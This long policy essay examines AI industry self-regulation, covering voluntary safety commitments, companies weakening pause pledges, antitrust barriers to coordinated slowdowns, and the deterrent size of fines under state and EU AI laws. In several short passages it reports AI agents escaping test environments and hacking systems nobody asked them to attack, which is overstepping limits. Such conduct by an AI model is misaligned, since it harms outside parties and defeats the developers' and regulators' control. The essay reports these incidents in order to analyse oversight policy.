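In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied the role of the law in self-regulation at American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The government offered lower penalties to companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations. Short and Toffel examined which facilities improved after taking up this offer and committing to police themselves.

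Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to follow through.

Surveillance helped and threats did not, perhaps because a company that promises under threat may only want the threat to go away, while one that volunteers is more likely to mean it. Surveillance can then help a willing company keep its promise, partly by reassuring it that its competitors are not getting away with doing less. This fits the behavior of conditional cooperators. The findings are discouraging about defectors, because the facilities most in need of reform were the least likely to reform themselves. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement.

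*Policing pollution*, from the Australian Institute of Criminology, similarly concludes that most firms' voluntary compliance with Responsible Care may depend on forcing the code on the minority who would otherwise take advantage of them.

### What AI developers share with these industries

| | Who can see a breach | Who can punish it | What the offender can lose | What stands behind the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
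| Maghribi traders | Partners and those they write to | Other traders | Future business | Courts, to a disputed extent |
| Diamond dealers | The other party, then arbitrators | The club and other dealers | Their livelihood | Courts that enforce awards |
| Nuclear operators | INPO's inspectors | Peers, insurers, the NRC | Standing, insurance, permission to operate | The NRC and pooled liability |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Mainly the company itself | The association, which expelled nobody | Little | Pollution law, but nothing that enforced the code |
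| AI developers | Their own staff and any outsiders they admit | Customers, recruits, governments | Some business and trust | Laws that vary from place to place |

The leading AI developers are few, like the nuclear utilities and unlike the 1,500 chemical companies. They have the technical skill to judge each other's work. They too could suffer for one another's mistakes, since a disaster caused by one company's model might bring strict rules for all of them.

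But AI companies' fates are less closely tied than those of the utilities. Customers who lose faith in one can switch to another within minutes, so a company's lapse may help its rivals. If an American accident led to strict American rules, Chinese developers might gain. A shared reputation is also not enough, since chemical companies had one and still did little to improve each other's pollution records.

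Reddy proposes applying the lessons of Price-Anderson to AI. If developers had to help pay for each other's accidents, each would have a reason to demand inspections of the rest. This arrangement wouldn't be purely voluntary, because Congress had to make nuclear operators share the costs. It would also do less to prevent the worst disasters, because a company cannot lose more than it has.

The biggest difference between the nuclear and AI industries is how much a company gains by being first. King and Lenox note that government regulation reduced competition among nuclear utilities. A utility lost little by telling others how it had prevented a shutdown. An AI developer that lets its competitors' experts inspect its work could give away the methods that keep it ahead. Independent inspectors would reduce this risk, although they might know less about the newest systems.

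Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, are more hopeful. They draw on nuclear power and aviation to argue that industry groups can make good use of AI companies' expertise, and they address recommendations to national regulators and the Frontier Model Forum, a group that leading AI companies founded. Even INPO's admirers have seen it as an addition to government regulation. When the commission on BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico considered a similar body for offshore drilling, its co-chairman said that the body would supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal. RAND sets out several possible arrangements for AI security, including government-enforced standards for high-risk developers and an industry consortium that certifies its members. The nuclear and diamond cases suggest that the consortium would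 need to control something its members could not do without, such as insurance or access to customers.

The new reactor startups, many founded by Silicon Valley entrepreneurs, resemble AI developers more than the old nuclear utilities do. In April 2026, Camacho reported that nine companies were in a federal program to get new reactors running by July 4. Only one of them had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, backed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped to join. An adviser to a third, Aalo, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework without knowing what oversight the NRC would create.

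These companies are in a hurry, and they have no working reactors to lose if someone else has an accident. Insurers may yet push them to join INPO once they have reactors to insure, but an AI developer doesn't need an insurer's approval to train its next model.

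## How well have AI companies kept their voluntary promises?

No insurer can stop an AI company from training a model, so the company's voluntary promises rest on softer pressures, such as the opinions of recruits, customers and the press. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, made an early case for cooperation. It argues that markets, liability and regulation normally give companies reasons to make their products safe, but that competition could still lead AI companies to invest too little in safety. It lists five conditions that make cooperation more likely. One is trust that the others will cooperate. The other four match the payoffs in the game between A and B: companies gain a lot if all are careful, lose little by being careful alone, gain little by rushing alone, and lose a lot if everyone rushes.

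### Recruits, customers and the press

Amodei asks recruits to tell rivals why they lost, as part of a strategy he calls the "Race to the Top". A company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competition for staff leads other companies to adopt it. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and that people underestimate these pressures because nobody directs them. The strategy works best for the leading company, but staying ahead also speeds up the whole field.

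Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's rivals then copy its speed as well as its safety practices. He believes that even the best practices in the industry are far from adequate. If he is right, spreading them isn't worth the added speed, especially since Amodei concedes that a company in second place can also get others to improve their practices.

Recruits can also choose only among existing companies, so if all of them weaken a promise, none loses recruits to another. And a recruit can see whether a company publishes safety reports, but not whether its executives ignored a warning. Reputation should therefore protect a promise better when outsiders can check it and the company gives up little by keeping it.

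### What companies promised the White House

In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, reward outsiders who report flaws, and protect their model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of a model. Nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept their promises, and there was no penalty for breaking them.

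Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers both scored every company on every question. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The companies' average score was 53 percent.

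| What companies promised | How many of the 16 showed that they did it |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report uses for which their models are unsuitable | 15 |
| Test for all the risks named in the commitments | 2 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 |

Wang and colleagues note that the market already rewards companies for reporting what their models can do. The average score for securing model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

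A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Companies had promised to protect their model weights but hadn't promised to publish how, and describing their defenses in detail may weaken them. But reputation can't enforce a promise if outsiders never learn whether the company kept it.

A high score doesn't prove that the promise changed a company's behavior either. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 percent, though both groups had at least 15 months to comply. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fit the commitments better. King and Lenox faced the same difficulty with the chemical industry, where the companies that joined a code already differed from the rest.

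### The promise to stop

Companies made a far more demanding promise at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a framework stating what level of risk it considered intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the model's risks below that level, as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Sixteen companies signed at the summit, and the number later rose to 20.

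The frameworks were due in February 2025. That month The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the original 16 signatories had not fully kept the promise, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI. By December, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories had still published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM and Samsung had published documents that covered only part of what they had promised. So only 12 of the 20 signatories had fully done even the easier half of the promise, writing a document.

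*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded those 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The median score was 18 percent and the highest was 34 percent. A company that copied the best provision any of the 12 had adopted on each criterion would have scored 54 percent. If competition leads companies to copy each other's good practices, it had done so only to a limited extent by 2025.

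The standard is demanding, and the researchers' own organization, SaferAI, helped develop it. SaferAI also helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third. The scores measure only what companies wrote in their frameworks, not whether they followed them. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the report on test results that it had promised in its framework.

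The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses AI companies' conduct more broadly. The institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, gave seven experts evidence collected up to June 2026 on 37 indicators and averaged their grades.

| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 | Safety index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
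| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

The other eight companies that signed the White House commitments scored from 13 percent (Apple) to 53 percent (IBM). G42 scored 24 percent for its framework, Magic 11 percent and Naver 10 percent. In the safety index, the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D−, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

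Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in all three columns. But all three studies give companies credit for publishing information, so a careful but secretive company would score badly in each.

### Restraint that depends on rivals

Companies choose their own thresholds under the Seoul commitments, so they can measure risk against what their competitors do. By the end of 2025, four leading developers had written a clause that allows this.

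| Company | When its safeguards can loosen or do not apply |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | If rivals lack equivalent safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
| OpenAI | If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" |
| Google DeepMind | It may cite "marginal risk increases relative to competitors" to justify a release |
| Meta | A threshold applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" a threat |

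OpenAI announced its clause in April 2025, when it updated its framework. Stelling and colleagues quote the other three, and warn that if one company lowers its standards, the baseline for the others drops too. Suppose each company allows itself 10 percent more risk than the riskiest model already on the market. After five releases, the riskiest model would be 61 percent riskier than the original, and after ten it would be 2.6 times as risky. OpenAI's version guards against this, at least on paper, because OpenAI also promised to announce when it lowers its standards and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

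One argument for these clauses, made by the Frontier Model Forum, is that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. A conditional cooperator would want this kind of exception, but so would an unwilling defector, and in both cases the company itself decides whether its rivals have been careless enough to trigger it.

Anthropic has gone furthest in explaining its reasons. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023, set out the safeguards that each level of capability would require. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy also included a commitment to pause. The early departures from the policy were small. In a log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that in 2024 it finished one round of tests three days late and then extended the interval between tests from three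 months to six. In May 2025 it narrowed a security standard so that it no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders.

Then, in February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to pause even if other developers did not. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the reason that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to follow the recommendations only where "we can be confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same". Anthropic also says the situation it fears has not yet arisen, so it gave up the commitment before keeping it had become hard.

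Whether this counts as breaking a promise depends on what the promise was. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, and it changed the text openly. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with Google DeepMind and xAI, which weakened their frameworks in 2025 without a clear justification. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded them on tests of hacking ability, and the final framework left them out.

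But some people had understood Anthropic's policy as a firm commitment. In a debate over *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one participant recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. An Anthropic executive, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, defended the company by saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

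The image of the mast comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his crew tie him up so that he can hear the Sirens without steering toward them, and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. Anthropic had no one to hold it to its policy in this way, because its own board could change the policy.

The change seems to have done Anthropic little harm. In July the Future of Life Institute's panel gave it the same C+ as the previous winter, still the highest grade of any company, although the reviewers complained that such retreats had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their own promises to pause. A customer or recruit who wanted to punish Anthropic therefore had no obviously better company to go to.

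Anthropic also strengthened some parts of the policy. It now publishes reports on the risks of its models and aims to have outsiders review them. Since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, has been able to request such a review and to approve or reject the reviewers the company selects. These provisions make it easier to see what Anthropic is doing, but they don't oblige it to stop.

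At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews dangerous capabilities, but the company's leaders can make decisions without it and accept whatever risk remains. The danger in that arrangement became clearer in September, when *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

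### From petition to accord

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development. The Future of Life Institute found that both endorsements depended on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, all stopping at the same time and on the same verifiable terms. Neither company offered to pause first, and neither said what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

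The July petition came from staff rather than management. Losing employees would hurt AI companies more than losing anyone else, so a threat to leave might have influenced them. But the petition asked the US government to act, and a company could ignore it without breaking any promise to its workers.

On August 4, leading AI companies met at the White House and agreed to let the government review their most advanced models under a voluntary framework. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the administration did not plan to publish the framework or the list of models it covers. Officials may be able to hold the companies to an unpublished promise, but recruits, customers and journalists can't, because they don't know its terms.

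Amodei then called for pacing in September, shortly after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about the dangers of AI. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

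Anthropic committed itself only to the first of the three steps in Amodei's plan, admitting outside evaluators. The second step, which includes limits on the pace of progress, requires the participation of other companies and in some cases the government. The third, coordination with China, requires the participation of states.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would admit them too. He also said the company could work on safety without waiting for new laws or an exemption from competition law. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceXAI, agreed that development needed to slow, but any of their companies could have slowed down that same day. OpenAI postponed selling shares to the public, saying it would wait until it could make confident safety decisions, but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion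 from private investors at the same time.

On September 29, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that each company should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
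2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved.

These demands are substantial. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia zero for internal audit because their frameworks did not mention it. If those companies now set up the second layer and it works, the accord will have changed something. But unlike the Seoul commitments, the four layers include no level of risk at which a company has to stop. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord created no new regulatory requirements, so a company that ignores it faces only embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

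### Inspectors with a desk and a badge

Anthropic and OpenAI did bring in independent evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access much like an employee's. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports themselves. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

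Both companies therefore kept their promises, within about five weeks in one case and two months in the other. They also did more than any company had promised before. In 2025, none of the 12 frameworks included a commitment to let outside evaluators report without interference.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the arrangement can work. Amodei compares the evaluators to the government supervisors who sit inside some banks, but the law requires those supervisors to be there and backs them with large fines. Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, the good ones will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If AI investors pay them as well as the engineers, they are hardly independent. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed in scandal. Karpf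 also quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who writes that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has at its own discretion.

The history of nuclear power supports part of this objection. METR lacks the backing of insurers and a regulator that INPO's inspectors had. But an evaluator without enforcement power can still expose breaches sooner, which gives even a fairly impatient developer more reason to keep its word. This assumes that somebody responds to the evaluator's reports, and without a law, that means rivals, customers and staff.

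Companies would also find it harder to expel the evaluators quietly than to change a clause in a policy. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced publicly that they had invited them, and METR could publicly announce its removal if it were expelled.

METR's presence in both companies could make Anthropic's conditional promises more useful. Anthropic has promised to follow its recommendations for the industry if it is confident that other developers are doing so, but so far it has had little basis for that confidence. With both companies' permission, METR could tell each whether the other was keeping to a shared standard. If Anthropic kept racing after learning that its rival was complying, outsiders would have good evidence that its conditions had been an excuse. Evaluators would also need similar access at Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, since any one of them could set the pace of development.

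### Did they keep only the cheap promises?

| Promise | Who can check it | What a breach costs | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Anyone, if the company publishes enough | Criticism | The average company showed that it had done about half |
| Publishing a framework, Seoul | Anyone | Criticism | 12 of 20 by the end of 2025 |
| Stopping if risks are intolerable, Seoul | Mainly the company | Criticism | Four leading developers weakened or dropped their own versions |
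| Government review, August 2026 | The government | Not public | Not public |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Auditors and a board committee | Embarrassment | Too early to tell |
| Embedded evaluators, 2026 | The evaluators | Bad publicity if they leave or complain | Anthropic and OpenAI let them in |

AI companies have mostly kept their voluntary promises. They did best at reporting what their models could do, which also advertises the models, and at giving evaluators access, which doesn't slow the companies down. They did worst at showing that they had secured their models, because security is expensive and hard for outsiders to see. Keeping the promise to stop would have set companies back the most in a race, and the leading companies weakened that promise before anyone could hold them to it.

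In at least one clear exception, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models, and all four gave up those bans between 2024 and 2026, so the limit Anthropic defended was narrower than its original ban.

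Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times it had no real choice. That seems fair. A company that sometimes makes sacrifices is better than one that never does, but a rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know in advance which promises the company will keep.

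The companies weakened their promises while doubting each other, as conditional cooperators would, but this doesn't establish that they defected unwillingly. Reputation alone, however, was too weak to make even the companies with the best safety grades keep a promise that might have caused them to lose the race.

### Who benefits from self-regulation?

Karpf reads the pacing proposals less charitably, arguing that Amodei sincerely worries about AI but puts commercial ambition first, and that each proposal suits Anthropic. The company wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, which would burden its competitors more. It also asked everyone to slow down while it was winning the race, when a slower pace would help preserve its lead.

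The burden of compliance also depends on a company's size. If the accord's four layers of control cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20 percent for one that earns $100 million. Large companies can therefore support rules of this kind at relatively little expense. They also helped to settle the August framework at the White House, and Fortune reports that smaller AI labs were unhappy that it would stay private.

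Another worry is that voluntary promises take the pressure off governments. David Sacks, by then an AI adviser to Trump, responded to the accord by saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as if nothing more were needed. Amodei called the accord only "a start". The text is consistent with both views, since the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

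The history so far suggests that voluntary promises can lead to laws as well as delay them. The companies made their 2023 commitments as a stopgap until regulation arrived. The safety frameworks also began as voluntary documents, and both the European Union and California have since built them into their rules. In his November essay, Amodei asks for legislation that would bind Anthropic along with everyone else, which suggests that the company isn't trying to avoid regulation, though it may hope to shape it.

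Turning a promise into law changes what companies are willing to promise. Stelling and colleagues explain that California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework. A company can avoid that risk by writing "we may" instead of "we will". Promising less is therefore the safest legal choice unless the law also sets out what a framework has to contain.

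## How can law bind an AI company that will not cooperate?

A company that never signed a safety pledge doesn't break a promise by racing. The companies that did sign could agree to slow down without it, or to stop doing business with it until it joins, but either agreement could be illegal.

### Rivals who agree to hold back

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slower pace, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under that section. They argue that paying customers get less for their money if the main rivals agree to improve their products more slowly than they would under competition (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

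*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs rely on what executives and their companies said in public, as they have no leaked emails. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that its joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver proves the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's reply proves they meant to go ahead anyway. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

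An antitrust suit over a joint slowdown could fail, because several companies can each favor a slower pace without agreeing on one or actually slowing down. But successful antitrust plaintiffs collect three times their losses, so even a doubtful case is a reason for caution. As an invented example, suppose a joint slowdown made subscriptions worth $2 a month less to 10 million people for a year. Those customers would lose $240 million, and the companies would owe $720 million if they lost the suit. New York's new AI safety law allows a fine of at most $1 million for a first violation, so in this example the companies would risk far more by slowing down together than one of them would by breaking a safety rule for the first time.

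Companies that agree to shut out a refuser also risk antitrust liability. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the maker of a gas burner complained that a trade association had denied it a seal of approval, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for its burners. The Supreme Court held that the maker had a valid antitrust claim if it could prove this. If cloud companies agreed not to rent chips to AI developers without a safety certificate, a developer they turned away could make a similar complaint.

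Good motives may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that barred members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court replied that the Sherman Act does not allow the defense that competition itself is harmful.

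### Exemption or guidance?

Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One said industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because an agency can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a bad law.

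The Justice Department can already tell companies in a "business review letter" whether it would challenge a plan, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can issue advisory opinions. The two agencies are revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that such existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

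A guidance letter from the Justice Department states what the department itself intends to do. It does not stop private customers from suing, so it would help least against the kind of case the companies now face.

An antitrust exemption looks unlikely. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies. The Trump administration dismissed the request as moat-digging, an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at once. But the requests are compatible, since either a law or a lawful agreement could reassure a company that will cooperate only if its rivals do.

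Of the two, only a law also binds a company that refuses to cooperate. A law avoids the antitrust problem too, because companies that each obey a statute are not making an agreement with one another. Even the plaintiffs say they do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation. One of the Chamber's experts thought regulation in advance was the right answer, because developers had shown that their own incentives would not protect the public.

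### How large must a fine be?

The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), treated lawbreaking as a choice that people make by comparing what they gain with what they expect to lose. If a breach is worth *G* to a company, and regulators catch it with probability *p* and fine it *F*, the fine deters the company only if

*pF* > *G*.

The European Union can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, or €15 million if that is more. Because the percentage applies to the previous year's turnover, the maximum fine can be small relative to the current revenue of a fast-growing company. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. In the same quarter of 2025, it was $1.4 billion.

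| Largest possible fine | Amount | Time Anthropic takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| New York, first violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York, later violations | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| EU, after a year at the 2025 pace | $168 million | 22 hours |
| EU, after a year at the 2026 pace | $2 billion | 11 days |

The gain from a breach is harder to estimate. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a developer of Anthropic's size skipped a compulsory six-week delay, and its early lead raised its revenue by a tenth for those six weeks, it would gain about $780 million, before the cost of serving the extra customers.

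A $1 million fine would not deter a company from seeking a gain of that size, even if regulators caught every breach. They would have to prove about 780 separate violations for the fines to cancel the gain. The EU's $2 billion fine deters the company if its chance of being caught is above 38 percent, but the $168 million ceiling is too low even if it is certain to be caught. If regulators caught only one breach in 20, the fine would have to exceed $15 billion.

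These figures leave out the prize for winning the race. A developer that expects a breach to decide the race compares the fine with the whole prize, and it cannot pay a fine larger than its assets. Small fines won't stop a company that is determined to race, but they can influence one that is nearly willing to comply, because a public finding of a violation may drive away customers and recruits.

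### Taking the gain away

A fine leaves the company with whatever it gained by breaking the rule, but a regulator that can block a release or a training run can prevent the gain. Suppose the EU's $2 billion fine came with a block that always arrived in time. A company caught breaking the rule would then pay the fine and gain nothing, so breaking it would lose money on average once the chance of detection passed 28 percent, compared with 38 percent under the fine alone.

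The difference between a fine alone and a fine with a block grows with the value of the breach. If the breach were worth $20 billion, the fine alone would not deter the company even if detection were certain. Adding the block would deter it only if the chance of detection were above 91 percent. At 50 percent, the company would still try, but the block would stop half of its attempts.

If the law requires a company to get approval first, delay also works in the regulator's favor, because the company has a reason to answer questions quickly. A regulator that seeks a fine instead has to build a case while the company carries on and gains from every postponement.

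The obvious objection to a power to block models is over-regulation. In the models of Han and colleagues, penalties for all unsafe conduct also suppressed harmless development. On the same assumption about revenue, mistakenly blocking a safe AI model for 90 days would cost its developer $1.7 billion, and its users would go without it. This is a good reason to limit the power to the few most capable models and to set a deadline for the regulator's decision.

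Blocking a model's release also doesn't stop its developer from using it to help build a better one, or thieves from stealing it. To deal with those risks, a regulator needs power over training and internal use, and it has to learn about both early enough to act.

### What the laws require now

California, New York and Illinois have adopted frontier AI safety laws based on the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The laws place heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Under the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

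| | In force | Distinctive duties | Largest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Report incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York | January 1, 2027 | Register with the state; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois | January 1, 2027 | Hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
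| European Union | Commission's powers since August 2, 2026 | Assess and reduce the risks of the most capable models | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million; limits on market access |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes New York's three-day deadline, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audits in Illinois. None of the three state laws requires a company to get approval before it trains or releases a model. The EU goes further, because the European Commission can evaluate a model itself and restrict its sale, as The Next Web explained in August.

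Legislators in both California and New York considered larger fines. Late changes to California's bill cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York cut its fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. An earlier California bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have tied fines to the cost of computing, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The fines would have been up to 10 percent of that cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $100 million and $300 million for a developer that had spent $1 billion on computing.

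The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* was intended to make developers take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but its cap on fines is the same however large the risk. New York also replaced a threshold based on computing power with one based on revenue, so a well-funded developer that trained a dangerous model before selling anything would escape the heavier duties.

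New York's RAISE Act can still grow stricter without another vote. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* adds that developers will fund the office through fees. But only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so an injured person can't sue under it.

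These laws have seen too little enforcement to judge how well they work. New York's and Illinois's have not yet taken effect. The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December, Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the EU's research exemption covers such tests, so the first case may depend on whether the law applies before a model goes on sale.

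A developer could not escape the EU's rules by moving its headquarters, because they apply to anyone who offers a model in the EU. If a company earned 15 percent of its revenue in Europe, losing that market for a year would cost it five times the maximum fine. But a company willing to give up its European customers could train and use its models elsewhere. A rule about training works only where the data centers are, which for the leading American developers is mainly the United States. American export controls also limit where else they could take the best chips, so a federal law would be harder to escape than a state or European one.

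### Catching a breach

The Commission learned of the escaped agents because the companies admitted what had happened. The law is harder to enforce against a company that hides a breach, because regulators cannot easily see how it uses a model internally.

Employees can provide evidence of breaches. California's law protects those who report dangers, and a whistleblower who uses the company's internal channel must get a monthly update on the investigation, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). In Illinois, auditors will provide a second source of evidence. If audits catch 30 percent of breaches and whistleblowers independently expose 20 percent, together they catch 44 percent. That would be enough for the EU's $2 billion fine to deter a breach in the example above, though neither would be enough alone.

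Legislators have also made some breaches harder to detect. The late changes in California limited certain categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm, so a company can keep some near misses to itself. Developers also no longer have to publish risk assessments for models they use internally. Instead, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, they must give summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. This protects trade secrets and still gives the state some warning, but rivals deciding whether to hold back cannot see the summaries.

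### Persuasion with a penalty behind it

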